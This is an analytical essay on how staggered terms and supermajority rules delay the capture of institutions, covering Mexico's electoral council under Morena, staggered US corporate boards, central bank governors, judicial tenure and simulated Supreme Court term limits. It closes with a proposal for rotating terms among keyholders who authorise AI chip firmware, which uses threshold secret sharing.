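The institute keeps the voter roll, audits parties' spending and allocates their broadcasting time (Cardiel Soto, 2026, *Estructura del Instituto Nacional Electoral*). A general council makes the institute's main decisions. The council's president and ten other councillors vote, while party representatives attend without a vote.

Councillors serve a single nine-year term. Cámara de Diputados' *Acuerdo de la Junta de Coordinación Política* (2026), published in the parliamentary gazette, quotes the constitutional procedure for choosing them:

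1. The Chamber of Deputies issues a public call for applications, which sets the deadlines for every later step.
2. A committee of five people assesses the applicants and shortlists five for each seat. The party leaders in the Chamber appoint three of the committee's members, and the National Human Rights Commission appoints two.
3. The party leaders try to agree on a slate, which needs two thirds of the deputies present.
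4. If they miss the deadline or lose the vote, the Chamber draws the winners by lot from the shortlists.
5. If the Chamber fails to do that in time, the Supreme Court holds the draw.

The terms end in batches of three, four and four, about three years apart, so it takes two batches to replace a majority of the eleven councillors. If a simple majority of deputies could choose councillors, a new government with that majority would wait between three and six years to choose most of the council. Mexican presidents serve six years, so the staggered terms alone would not delay this beyond a single presidency. The two-thirds rule makes the council harder to take over.

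### Four rounds of appointments

| Date chosen | Seats | How | Terms end | Could Morena's bloc choose alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2017 | 3 | 336 votes to 32 | 4 April 2026 | No, it was in opposition |
| 22 July 2020 | 4 | 399 votes to 5 | 26 July 2029 | Probably not |
| 31 March 2023 | 4, including the president | By lot | 3 April 2032 | No |
| 21 April 2026 | 3 | 334 votes to 127 | 21 April 2035 | Yes |

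In 2017 the established parties shared the seats. According to Moreno and Velázquez Grunstein's *Anexo al artículo “Tres visiones sobre las elecciones judiciales 2025”* (2026), one new councillor, Jaime Rivera, said openly that the conservative National Action Party (PAN) had proposed him. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who then led Morena and became Mexico's president the next year, called the selection a "corrupt simulation".

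López Obrador's alliance won 308 of the Chamber's 500 seats in 2018, and new allies and defectors later brought it close to two thirds. The two-thirds rule counts only the deputies present, so 273 votes would have been enough in July 2020, when 409 took part. The alliance might have reached that number alone if its opponents had stayed away, but they would surely have attended a contested vote. Instead, nearly all the deputies who took part backed the same four candidates. Mario Delgado, Morena's leader in the Chamber, said that they "belong to nobody". Press reports linked one, Norma Irene de la Cruz, to Morena, and another, Carla Humphrey, to factions of both Morena and the PAN. Uuc-kib Espadas had belonged to an older left-wing party until 2007, and Martín Faz had no known party ties.

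By 2023 the bloc had only a simple majority. Talks on four consensus candidates failed, and in the early hours of 31 March the Chamber chose Guadalupe Taddei by lottery as the council's president, along with Jorge Montaño, Arturo Castillo and Rita Bell López Vences as councillors. Mexico News Daily's *Chamber of Deputies resorts to lottery to elect new INE chief* reported that one of Taddei's cousins ran federal social programmes in the state of Sonora and that a niece sat in the state congress for Morena. Taddei, who had run Sonora's electoral institute, denied any partiality. A week before the draw, the Supreme Court had suspended a law that critics said would weaken the institute. López Obrador had proposed the law after a more ambitious plan failed.

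The 2024 election gave Morena and its two allies, the Greens and the Labour Party, 73% of the Chamber's seats. In April 2026 they chose three councillors against the votes of the main opposition parties, with 26 more votes than they needed. According to the *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (SCJN, 2026), the Supreme Court's digest of the official gazette, the terms of Blanca Yassahara Cruz García, Frida Denisse Gómez Puga and Arturo Manuel Chávez López run from 22 April 2026 to 21 April 2035.

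Chávez López had twice been an adviser to Claudia Sheinbaum, Mexico's president since October 2024, and had never worked in election administration. Morena's leader in the Chamber, Ricardo Monreal, answered that Chávez López had scored 99 out of 100 in the selection exam, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico’s Electoral Council Gets Three New Members as Sheinbaum Ally Arturo Chávez* (2026). Of the other two new members, Cruz García was president of Puebla's state electoral body, and Gómez Puga worked in the internal audit office of Tamaulipas's.

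### What the lottery does to bargaining

The 2023 lottery filled four seats in one night, whereas Spain's parties took years to replace some constitutional judges. Once the deadlines start, a party can still block a slate of candidates but can't keep a seat empty for long. The lottery also prevents the kind of vacancies that left the US Federal Election Commission without a quorum.

However, the lottery makes the shortlist much more important. Mexico News Daily cited a report in El País that most of the twenty finalists in 2023 were close to Morena, and the PAN accused the selection committee of being close to Morena too. If three of the five people on every list favour the government, each draw has a 60% chance of picking a friendly councillor. Over four seats, the government can expect 2.4 friendly councillors and has a 48% chance of getting at least three.

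A government that has to share the seats equally with the opposition gets two. If the shortlist favours the government, it therefore does better on average by letting the talks fail, as long as it can accept the risk of a bad draw. The opposition should prefer a deal, but it can no longer threaten to hold out for one, so the lottery weakens the minority's veto even though the two-thirds rule remains in force.

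The press linked two of the four people drawn by lot, Taddei and Montaño, to Morena, as many as an equal split would have given the party. But Taddei also got the institute's presidency, which soon became more powerful.

### When did Morena get its majority?

| Measure | Date | Time since Morena took office |
|---|---|---|
| Most councillors had joined under Morena | 31 March 2023 | 4 years 4 months |
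| Newspapers said that it controlled the council | 22 April 2026 | 7 years 5 months |
| Its bloc alone has chosen most councillors | July 2029 at the earliest | 10 years 8 months |

After the 2023 draw, eight of the eleven councillors had joined since Morena took office. The opposition had voted for four of them and a lottery had picked the other four, so they were not all Morena's choices.

On 22 April 2026 several newspapers wrote that the governing movement had secured control of the institute, according to IECM's *Monitoreo vespertino* (2026), a press digest by Mexico City's electoral institute. The Rio Times also reported that a clear majority of councillors now had professional ties to the governing coalition. In 2023, by contrast, critics were accusing López Obrador of trying to take control. The 2026 date is less certain than the first because it depends on what journalists meant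 by control, and some critics may have said the same earlier.

Press reports suggest a similar date. They had linked de la Cruz, Taddei and Montaño to Morena by 2023, and the three councillors who joined in April 2026 brought the number to six of eleven. It took roughly three years to go from a council whose members had mostly joined under Morena to one with a majority the press considered friendly to the party. On the strictest count, though, Morena's bloc has chosen only three councillors by itself.

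The bloc held a simple majority of the Chamber throughout this period. If that had been enough to elect councillors, it could have picked all four in 2020 and all four in 2023, giving it a majority of the council after four years and four months. The staggered terms caused that part of the delay. The two-thirds rule added three more years by the newspapers' date, and more than six by the strict count, so it delayed Morena about as much as the staggering did.

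When the new Chamber met in September 2024, the bloc held two thirds of the seats and no longer needed anyone else's votes. Only the councillors' terms still delayed its appointments. It waited nearly twenty months for the next three council seats to open and has to wait until 2029 for another four.

### A majority that voted against Morena's law

In October 2024 the council opposed one of Morena's laws, even though eight of its eleven councillors had joined while Morena was in power. Appointing the institute's executive directors had required the votes of at least eight councillors. Morena's legislative majority changed the law so that Taddei, the council's president, could appoint them alone.

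On 30 October the council voted six to five to challenge the change before the Supreme Court. Only three councillors remained from before Morena came to power, so at least three of the six votes came from later appointees. A captured council would be unlikely to challenge a law that the governing party had just passed.

The challenge failed. In February 2025 the Supreme Court's judges found by six votes to three that the law harmed the institute's autonomy, but they needed eight votes to strike it down. Taddei used the power to fill three senior posts, according to Moreno and Velázquez Grunstein. Morena had moved an important power from a council it did not control to a president widely considered friendly. The two-thirds rule did not prevent this because it applies to the choice of councillors, not to ordinary laws about their powers.

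### The vote on how to share out seats

The council's vote of 30 November 2026 looks more like capture. Mexico fills 200 of the Chamber's 500 seats by proportional representation, and the constitution caps a party's share of all seats at eight percentage points above its share of the vote. The council applies this cap to each party separately. The opposition wanted it to apply to whole coalitions, because allied parties can otherwise divide their seats so that each stays under its cap.

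Whether the cap on seats applies to a whole coalition determines who can elect councillors. *Sobrerrepresentación es fraude a Constitución; INE y Tribunal deben frenarlo* (2026), an unomasuno article on former councillor Claudia Zavala's criticism of the system, reports that Morena's bloc won 54% of the vote in 2024. A coalition-wide cap would have limited the bloc to about 62% of the seats, or 310, which is 24 short of two thirds of a full Chamber. The bloc would then probably have had to bargain over the three council seats it filled alone in April 2026.

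The council voted nine to one, with Faz against, to keep its existing method for the 2027 election. The session ended by video call because opposition politicians had occupied the council's meeting room, according to Aristegui Noticias' *9-1 y por Zoom* (2026). Chávez López, Humphrey, Espadas and de la Cruz argued that the constitution sets the limit for each party and that the council cannot rewrite it. Faz replied that the gap between votes and seats was undeniable and that coalition agreements weakened pluralism.

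The nine-to-one vote is weak evidence of capture, because the method dates from 2015, three years before Morena took office, and the constitution's wording supports it. Castillo and López Vences also voted with the majority, and neither had known party ties when the Chamber drew their names. The vote still matters for the institute's future, because the deputies elected in 2027 will choose four new councillors in 2029.

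A stronger suspicion concerns the electoral tribunal, which hears appeals against the institute. In 2024, while some of its seats were empty, it upheld the same method by four votes to one. Murayama (2026), in *Sufragio efectivo, no sobrerrepresentación*, points out that Morena later extended the terms of the four judges who had voted for the method. That doesn't prove a bargain, but other judges can now see that a governing majority may lengthen the terms of those who rule in its favour, which is the kind of temptation a ban on reappointment is supposed to remove.

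### Taddei's resignation and the government's denial

Taddei resigned in October 2026 after irregularities in the institute's contracts came to light. The Chamber received her resignation on 26 October (Castellanos and Mendoza, 2026, *Cámara de Diputados recibe renuncia de Taddei*). Federal auditors have since found 89 links between 83 people and seven companies that supplied the institute.

President Sheinbaum accused Taddei of betraying the country and denied that either she or López Obrador had backed her appointment. She said Taddei got the post because the parties could not agree and the Chamber had to draw lots, according to Bonilla (2026), in *CSP*. The Chamber did draw lots, but López Obrador praised Taddei as "professional" and "honest" on the day her name was drawn, and Morena's deputies and senators later gave her control of the senior appointments.

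The council began to reverse course within days. It approved 17 of the 24 appointments Taddei had proposed and delayed the other seven. Castillo, who had joined in the same draw as Taddei, proposed reporting the irregularities to federal prosecutors.

The councillors whom Morena's bloc chose alone have served only since April, so their records are short. In his selection interview, Chávez López said the institute needed "more democrats and fewer bureaucrats" and called for abolishing unnecessary posts. Gómez Puga said her first priority would be stricter oversight of party spending, especially on social media. Neither statement is much evidence of whether they would rule against the government in a close election.

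Cruz García, also one of the three, is now the council's provisional president. The columnist Sánchez Cano (2026) argues in *El INE, con Taddei o sin ella, seguirá bajo control de la* that the governing movement will keep control of the institute with or without Taddei. By the press's count of party ties, her departure leaves five of ten councillors friendly to the movement, one short of a majority.

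### The vacancy that the lottery cannot fill

Cuarto Poder's *La vacante que pone en jaque al INE* explains that with ten councillors the council can split five to five, and that a 2011 ruling by the electoral tribunal denies its president a casting vote. Five votes are therefore now enough to stop a proposal, instead of the six needed on a full council.

The lottery should prevent a long vacancy, but it is triggered only when deadlines set by the Chamber's public call expire, so it cannot happen until the Chamber issues the call. In early November the party leaders postponed the call after the PAN set eight conditions for supporting it. *JUCOPO aplaza convocatoria para la presidencia del INE; van 27 renuncias* (Semanario ZETA, 2026) also reports that 27 people had resigned by then. On 18 November the PAN asked the electoral tribunal to order the Chamber to act.

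Monreal denied any unlawful delay. In a report to the tribunal on 24 November, he argued that the parties were still seeking agreement, that deputies also had a budget to pass, and that the institute could work with ten councillors, according to Cuarto Poder's *Niegan retraso en convocatoria para renovación del INE*. The PAN's leader in the Chamber, Elías Lixa, said that Morena wanted an incomplete institute until after the 2027 election (Domínguez, 2026, *Demandan diputados de PAN “convocatoria transparente contra corrupción en INE ya*). The PAN's conditions contributed to the delay, but Morena's bloc has the votes to issue the call and elect a president without the PAN. Monreal says the bloc wants to avoid accusations of imposing its choice.

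Four former presidents of the institute and its predecessor asked the parties to consider agreeing on an entirely new council, but Morena's bloc refused. Aristegui Noticias' *Mayoría morenista descarta renovar Consejo General del INE* (2026) quotes Monreal calling their warnings "very fatalistic" and a new council legally unworkable. The Chamber's president, Raúl Bolaños-Cacho of the Greens, said that replacing all ten councillors during an election would cause more instability. He has a point, but fixed terms now also protect the three councillors his own bloc chose alone.

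Taddei's successor will serve only the rest of her term, until April 2032. The four terms that began in 2020 end in July 2029. Moreno and Velázquez Grunstein warned that a planned electoral reform could change that date, and newspapers in April expected the reform in May. All four councillors were still in office on 30 November 2026, when they voted on the seat-sharing method, and by then the Chamber's leaders had ruled out replacing the council.

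If the dates hold, a party that takes the presidency from Morena in October 2030 will have no scheduled vacancies to fill until April 2032, when four terms end. Three more end in April 2035, four and a half years into the new presidency. The new governing party would need two thirds of the deputies present at both votes to choose all seven councillors on its own. If Morena and its allies still held more than a third of the Chamber, they could block any slate and leave the choice to the lottery.

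## What has been measured across many boards, banks and courts

The takeovers and stalemates described so far are too few, and their politics too different, to show how often long or staggered terms work. Researchers have compared larger numbers of hostile bids for US companies, changes of central bank governor, and constitutional rules on judges. They have also simulated how eighteen-year terms would have changed the US Supreme Court.

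The evidence on companies is the clearest. Companies with a staggered board that a hostile bidder could not get around were almost twice as likely to stay independent. The evidence on central banks and courts is weaker, and it suggests that the rules for choosing and removing members matter more than the length of their terms.

### Two elections to win a company

Shareholders of a US company normally elect all its directors every year. With a staggered board, they usually elect a third of the directors each year for three-year terms. In 1998, 58% of large US public companies had staggered boards (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002, *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*).

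A hostile bidder is a buyer whose offer the board opposes. Shareholders may want to sell, but the board can use a "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive to buy more than a set share of the company without the board's consent. Only the board can withdraw the pill, so the bidder has to replace a majority of the directors. If the board is staggered, the bidder has to win director elections at two annual meetings to do that.

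The table gives the wait for a bidder whom all the shareholders support, depending on when the bid arrives.

| How shareholders elect the board | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directors every year | None | 1 year | 6 months |
| A third of directors every year | 1 year | 2 years | 18 months |
| All directors together every third year | None | 3 years | 18 months |

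The last arrangement is a useful comparison, although state law does not allow it. Staggering leaves the average wait unchanged and narrows the spread, as it does on the nine-seat model board. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the shortest wait matters most, because few buyers can leave a large purchase undecided for a year. Removing the chance of a short wait deters many more bidders than making a long wait longer.

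Having to win two elections also makes it harder for a bidder to set a price. Shareholders rarely elect a bidder's candidates without a firm offer, so the bidder has to name a price before the first election and keep it open until the second. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, with equal probability. The bidder could run it better, so it is always worth 20% more to the bidder. Shareholders will refuse a $110 offer if the value rises to $130. If it falls to $70, they will accept, and the bidder will pay $110 a share for a company worth $84 a share to it.

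Raising the offer to $130 does not help, because the shareholders would sell in either case but the company would be worth only $120 to the bidder on average. If there were a single election a year from now, the bidder could wait to see the company's value and then make an offer that suited both sides.

The guaranteed minimum wait has a close equivalent in public institutions, but this second obstacle does not, because a political party does not have to name a price in advance.

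### What makes a staggered board effective

Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" only if a bidder cannot get around it. The staggering must be in the company's charter, which shareholders cannot amend without the board's agreement. Shareholders must also be unable to remove directors without cause, or to enlarge the board and fill the new seats themselves.

Governments can get around staggered terms in similar ways. President Trump dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission, Morena's majority moved powers to the president of Mexico's electoral institute by ordinary law, and a legislature can add seats to a court. Bebchuk and colleagues' conditions would rule out dismissing directors and adding seats, but not moving the board's powers elsewhere.

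The sample contains all 92 hostile bids for US companies that began and ended between 1996 and 2000. Of the target companies, 56 had staggered boards, but 11 of these boards did not meet the conditions for being effective. The table compares the 45 companies that had effective staggered boards with the other 47.

| Outcome | Effective staggered board | No effective staggered board |
|---|---|---|
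| Independent after 9 months | 27 (60%) | 16 (34%) |
| Sold to another buyer by then | 11 (24%) | 16 (34%) |
| Sold to the first bidder by then | 7 (16%) | 15 (32%) |
| Independent after 30 months | 21 (47%) | 11 (23%) |
| Sold to another buyer by then | 17 (38%) | 20 (43%) |
| Sold to the first bidder by then | 7 (16%) | 16 (34%) |

No bidder won two elections against an effective staggered board, and only one such contest reached a first shareholder vote. In August 1996 the medical company U.S. Surgical offered $18 a share for Circon, almost 70% above the market price. It won two seats on Circon's board in October 1997 and planned to win control a year later. It dropped the bid after selling itself to a company that did not make hostile acquisitions. One Circon director had advised waiting because "something will happen". Circon sold itself to another buyer in September 1998 for 17% less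 than the original offer.

The table shows a similar pattern. Between nine and thirty months after the bid, six more companies with effective staggered boards were sold, all to buyers other than the first bidder. The delay gave directors time to find another buyer or wait for the first bidder to give up.

Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%, after adjusting for deal size, the price offered, bid type and whether the company was incorporated in Delaware. Staggered boards that did not meet the conditions for being effective had no clear effect, but the sample included only eleven of them, so it could have missed a modest effect.

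The sample is small, and a rough calculation from the counts puts the true gap at nine months between 6 and 46 percentage points. The thirty-month figures also include some companies classed as independent before thirty months had passed, because follow-up on recent bids stopped in December 2000.

The companies with effective staggered boards were also larger, with a median size of $704 million compared with $280 million for the rest, and they may have differed in other ways. The managers most determined to stay independent may have been the ones who adopted staggered boards. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that shareholders had almost stopped approving new staggered boards by 1990, so most targets' boards reflected decisions made years before the bids. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because ownership and management culture can last for decades. They also did not adjust for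 how many shares the company's own managers held, which affects whether a bid can succeed.

### Airgas and the January meeting

In 2010 Air Products, a maker of industrial gases, tried to shorten the wait by moving an election. It had offered $60 a share for its competitor Airgas in February and raised the offer to $65.50 by September, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2010). Airgas's board refused each time. The board had a poison pill, and its nine members were divided into three groups.

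At the annual meeting on 15 September, Air Products won all three seats up for election. Shareholders also approved its proposal to hold the next annual meeting in January 2011, only four months later. Holders of 45.8% of all shares voted for the proposal, a majority of the votes cast, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues Important Opinion for Corporations with Staggered Boards* (2010). If Air Products had won three more seats in January, it would have held six of the nine.

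Airgas's charter said that directors' terms ended at the annual meeting in the third year after their election. For the next three directors, that year was 2011, so a meeting in January 2011 arguably satisfied the wording. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, accepted this reading in October. On 23 November the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision and struck down the change. It held that cutting the terms so short was a "de facto removal" that the charter did not allow, according to Bayard (2010).

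The ruling restored most of the delay. Counting from February 2010, the January meeting would have given Air Products a majority after about eleven months. Without that meeting, it had to wait nineteen months, until around September 2011.

In December 2010 Air Products raised its offer to $70 and called the offer final. The three Airgas directors it had nominated joined the rest of the board in rejecting the price as too low. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery allowed Airgas to keep its poison pill, and Air Products withdrew.

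Air Products had nominated the three directors, but their legal duty was to Airgas's shareholders, and as board members they could see Airgas's own forecasts. Like Lula's appointees at Brazil's central bank, who raised interest rates against his wishes, they show that the number of appointees can be a poor guide to how a board will vote. Even if Air Products had won its second set of seats in January, it might not have had six votes for its offer.

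### The dispute over shareholders' money

Critics of the 2002 study mostly accepted that staggered boards delay takeovers. Gordon, in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, asked whether anyone should be shocked that such defences do what companies adopt them to do. The main dispute is whether the delay harms shareholders.

Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that effective staggered boards cost the shareholders of target companies 8–10% of the value of their shares. They proposed that courts should stop managers from using a poison pill after losing one election over a bid. Bainbridge, in *Director primacy in corporate takeovers*, agreed that companies had adopted staggered boards largely as a takeover defence, but argued for leaving the decision about a bid to the directors.

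Earlier studies found that companies with staggered boards were worth less than companies without them. But *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) reports that, among companies followed from 1978 to 2015, adopting a staggered board was associated with a rise in value. This may be because directors whose seats are safe for a few years can make investments that pay off slowly.

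Both findings can be true, because the first concerns companies that had already received an attractive offer and the second concerns companies in general. A board that can refuse a good offer might still manage the company better in ordinary years. Neither finding undermines the evidence that staggering delays a takeover.

### Central bank governors after a change of government

A new government usually cannot change a central bank's whole board at once, but it may be able to replace the governor. *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (Cukierman and Webb, 1995) measures how often governors were replaced within six months of a political change, and uses that frequency as an index of a central bank's political vulnerability. Governors were more likely to lose their posts in those six months than at other times, and much more so in developing countries than in industrial democracies.

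The index measures what governments did, which makes it more informative than a list of the terms set by law. But some of the governors replaced within six months had reached the end of their terms. Also, a governor who starts following the new government's wishes may keep the job, which makes the bank look less vulnerable than it is.

*Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) covers governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. A governor was more likely to be replaced in a given year if more of the legal term had passed, which suggests that terms influence when governors leave. Elections, political instability and high inflation also raised the chance of replacement.

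Economists had often treated frequent changes of central bank governor as a sign that a bank lacked independence, and had found higher inflation in countries where governors changed often. But if high inflation gets governors dismissed, the same pattern would appear even if independence had no effect on prices. Once researchers allowed for this effect of inflation on dismissals, turnover no longer helped to explain differences in inflation between countries.

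A governor's party ties also matter. *Party politics and the survival of central bank governors* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2014) examined the biographies of every governor in 30 European democracies from 1945 to 2012. Right-wing governments chose governors with a right-wing party background half the time. Left-wing governments chose left-wing governors 30% of the time and right-wing ones 23% of the time, so it was often hard to infer a governor's politics from the government that appointed them.

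Central bank governors tied to the party in government faced a 50% lower risk of removal than governors who were nonpartisan or tied to the opposition. Ennser-Jedenastik adjusted for the economy, the governor's age, term limits, the bank's formal independence and the country's stability. This is a relative risk, so if one in ten of the other governors were removed in a given year, about one in twenty of the government's allies would be.

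Ennser-Jedenastik's chart tracks governors leaving office for any reason, so this pattern may not show that fixed terms protect governors unevenly. A government can change its governor without dismissing anyone, by declining to reappoint an opponent or by making the job so unpleasant that the governor resigns. Protection from removal would prevent neither. A non-renewable term would take away the government's choice about reappointment, but the governor could still resign.

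Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence*, studied democracies from 1991 to 2020 and measured how far each ruling party served its leader personally. Governments with more personalist parties were more likely to press the central bank in public, nearly always for looser money, and to start changing the law to reduce its independence. A board's term lengths may therefore delay capture less under a personalist leader than under an ordinary party, because such a leader is more likely to try to change the rules.

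These studies of governors provide little evidence about staggering, because a governor is only one member of a board and often has one vote. Lula waited two years to replace Roberto Campos Neto, but the board's majority changed because two other terms ended on the same day.

### Which written protections go with independent courts

*Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) tests which constitutional protections for judges are associated with independence in practice. It compares constitutions from around the world on six protections: a statement that the courts are independent, secure tenure, rules that involve more than one body in choosing judges, a difficult removal procedure, limited grounds for removal, and a ban on cutting judges' pay.

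Only the rules on choosing and removing judges were associated with greater independence, and they worked in combination. Making judges hard to remove protects one party's choices if that party can fill every vacancy, as happened at Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. Requiring several bodies to agree on new judges achieves little if one of those bodies can dismiss the judges at will.

Secure tenure, which Melton and Ginsburg defined as appointment for life, made no measurable difference on its own. This is only limited evidence against long terms, because their measure grouped courts with nine-year staggered terms together with courts whose judges the government reappoints every three years. They did not test whether nine years protect a court better than five, or whether staggering helps.

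The link was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries where other institutions could check the executive. Judges in established democracies may be independent by custom, whatever the constitution says, which would make the effect of written rules harder to detect there.

### Replaying the US Supreme Court with eighteen-year terms

Under life tenure, the number of appointments a president makes to the US Supreme Court depends on when justices die or choose to retire. Jimmy Carter made none in four years, while Donald Trump made three in his first term. Between 1969 and 2021, Republicans held the presidency 62% of the time and made 79% of the appointments. Staggered eighteen-year terms would open one seat every two years.

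No data exist on how such a court would behave, so Chilton and colleagues simulated it. They used the real presidents and Senates from 1937 to 2020 to estimate who would have sat on the court if Congress had adopted each of five proposals. For each proposal, they ran a fifty-year simulation from every starting year between 1937 and 1970. New justices joined at 55 and died at the rates seen among federal judges, so some died before their terms ended.

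The proposals set similar terms but treat sitting justices differently. The table's third column gives the total years of service of all the justices the president in office at the start would appoint. Two full eighteen-year terms would total 36 years.

| Proposal | What happens to sitting justices | Years of service appointed by the first president | Average years until all nine seats have eighteen-year terms |
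|---|---|---|---|
| UVA Plan | New justices replace them on a fixed schedule | 46.9 | 10.6 |
| Khanna Bill | They stay for life alongside the new justices | About 33 | 34.6 |
| Justices on Deck | They stay for life, and new justices wait for a seat | About 23 | 34.6 |
| Renewal Act | They stay for life, and fixed terms start after the last one leaves | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| Northwestern Plan | They stay for life, and some scheduled appointments lapse | 47.8 | 52.4 |

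A reform meant to equalise presidents' influence can favour whoever is in office when it begins. That president would gain most under the Renewal Act, because justices appointed before the last life-tenured justice left could serve more than eighteen years. The UVA Plan takes effect soonest, but it also gives the first president an unusually large share of the court.

This also makes agreement difficult. Chilton and colleagues, writing when Republican appointees held a supermajority on the court, pointed out that Republicans would probably object to limiting sitting justices' terms, and that Democrats would be at a disadvantage if the limits applied only to new justices.

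In the simulations, all five proposals made lopsided courts less common. In reality, presidents of one party had appointed at least three-quarters of the justices in 59.5% of the years from 1937 to 2020. The typical simulated share of such years ranged from 27.5% under the Khanna Bill to 41.2% under Justices on Deck. Under the proposals, one party also controlled the presidency, Congress and the court's majority at the same time in about a quarter of years, instead of a third.

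In reality, the court's majority passed from one party's appointees to the other's 0.9 times every twenty years, or about once every twenty-two years. In the simulations, it changed 1.6 times every twenty years under the UVA Plan, or about once every twelve years, and less often than in reality under the other four plans. Under the slower plans, however, life-tenured justices remained for much of each fifty-year simulation, and the Northwestern Plan's average transition lasted longer than the simulation itself. The lower rates are therefore not good evidence that most eighteen-year proposals would make the court more stable. The UVA Plan is the best guide to a court on which staggered terms are fully in place.

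A less lopsided court can change majorities more often, because one new member can be enough to shift control when the court is closely split. In the simulations, about 60% of new justices joined when the split between the parties' appointees was five to four. A government with no allies on such a court would wait eight to ten years for a majority, but one that starts with four of the nine seats may need only one vacancy. New presidents' parties also already held some seats on the US regulatory commissions that Devins and Lewis studied.

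More frequent changes of majority could make the law less predictable. Vanderbilt University's *Supreme Court term limits could lead to constitutional whiplash* (2019) describes a simulation by Christopher Sundby and Suzanna Sherry of how eighteen-year terms would have affected *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a right to abortion. They found the court could have overturned and reinstated it up to three times. The real court, under life tenure, overturned *Roe* once, in 2022. As Chilton and colleagues note, the simulated result depends largely on whether justices follow the views of the president who appointed them or respect earlier decisions.

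The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Term Limits* argues that regular turnover would make the court better reflect the public's values, which is also why critics fear it. Compared with life tenure, an eighteen-year term can speed up a change of majority, because justices can no longer time their retirements to keep a seat for their party. Elsewhere, lawmakers introduced fixed terms to slow a new government down.

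The simulations also assume that elections would have turned out the same whatever happened on the court, and that the Senate would have confirmed a nominee for each vacancy. The second assumption is more doubtful. Under some of the proposals, 11% of the appointments to replace justices who left early fell in the last year of a presidential term while the other party controlled the Senate. The Senate ignored Merrick Garland's nomination under the same conditions in 2016. With five-to-four splits so common, the opposing party would have had a strong reason to do the same.

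### Why the correlations are hard to read as causes

The company and court studies both found that a term protects a member only when other rules support it. Staggered boards had a clear effect when bidders could neither remove directors nor add seats, and life tenure was associated with independent courts only when the rules on choosing and removing judges were also strong. The central bank studies found that the legal term is a poor guide to how long governors actually serve, as it is at the Federal Reserve.

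None of this proves that writing longer or staggered terms into law would make a given institution more independent. Independence could instead come first, because politicians who already respect judges and don't plan to interfere with them can easily give them strong legal protection. Politicians who expect to lose the next election also have a reason to protect officials from the next government, as Brazil's 2021 central bank law did in practice. Close elections would then explain both the legal protection and the independence.

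Boston, Carlson and colleagues argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that when rival parties make a legislature ineffective, courts can fill the gap and become more independent in practice, even without any change in the law. If so, a comparison of countries that left out political competition could credit long terms with an effect that came from divided politics. It would then also overstate how long the same terms would hold back a party that won everything.

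The measures of independence also have problems. Experts who rate a country's courts know what its constitution says, and this may influence their ratings. Turnover is low both when a government cannot remove a central bank governor and when it has no wish to because the governor obeys. Legal protections also tend to occur together, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a nine-year term from that of a rule on removal.

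A sudden rule change that the institution did not choose gives better evidence. This happened in the Airgas case, when the Court of Chancery weakened staggered boards in October 2010 and the Delaware Supreme Court restored their strength about six weeks later. In *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang studied how share prices responded to the two rulings and concluded that investors thought staggered boards lowered companies' value. Their method addresses the problem that weak companies may be more likely to adopt staggered boards, but it measures investors' opinions over a few days, not whether bidders later won control.

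Such an experiment is rare in public institutions. The terms of judges and central bankers are supposed to restrain politicians, but those same politicians are usually the ones who change the terms, and they do so when it suits them.

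## A rotation schedule for AI compute keyholders

Researchers who propose shared control of AI chips have written a good deal about how many parties should approve a decision, but very little about how long each approver should serve. The experience of boards, banks and courts can fill part of that gap. If there are nine keyholders and any seven can act, staggered twelve-year terms would keep a four-year government from controlling seven keys, even if two holders were on its side from the start and it could replace one who left early. The same protection against an eight-year government would require 24-year terms, which are long enough to create other problems.

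### What keyholders would approve

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can stop the chip from running. The guarantee processor's firmware (its built-in software) contains the rules it enforces, so whoever can sign a firmware update decides what the chip may do. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that is, with options ranging from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

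Under this design, keyholders could issue the licences that chips need before running computations above a certain size, and could let those licences expire. They could approve a single large training run, the process that produces a new AI model, or allow a finished model to run only on named machines with its safeguards in place. Their greatest power would be changing the rules, because a rule change might alter who has to sign the next one.

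The keyholders' workload depends on where an agreement sets its limits on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that a chip performs. These four would ban training above a threshold that ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of them would also require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP. For both thresholds, the strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest, so keyholders under one agreement might have far more requests to decide than keyholders under another.

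### How any seven of nine keys can act

The simplest arrangement gives each holder a separate key. Every chip stores a list of the nine holders and carries out an instruction once it has valid signatures from seven of them. Anyone can see who signed. But replacing a holder means changing the list on every chip, and somebody has to authorise the change.

The alternative is to divide one key into shares. In a method named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the key is the height at which a secret curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the curve. If two holders are enough to act, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, so that three holders get the numbers 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis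 anywhere. For an action threshold of seven, the curve is one that takes seven points to determine. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint of the key.)

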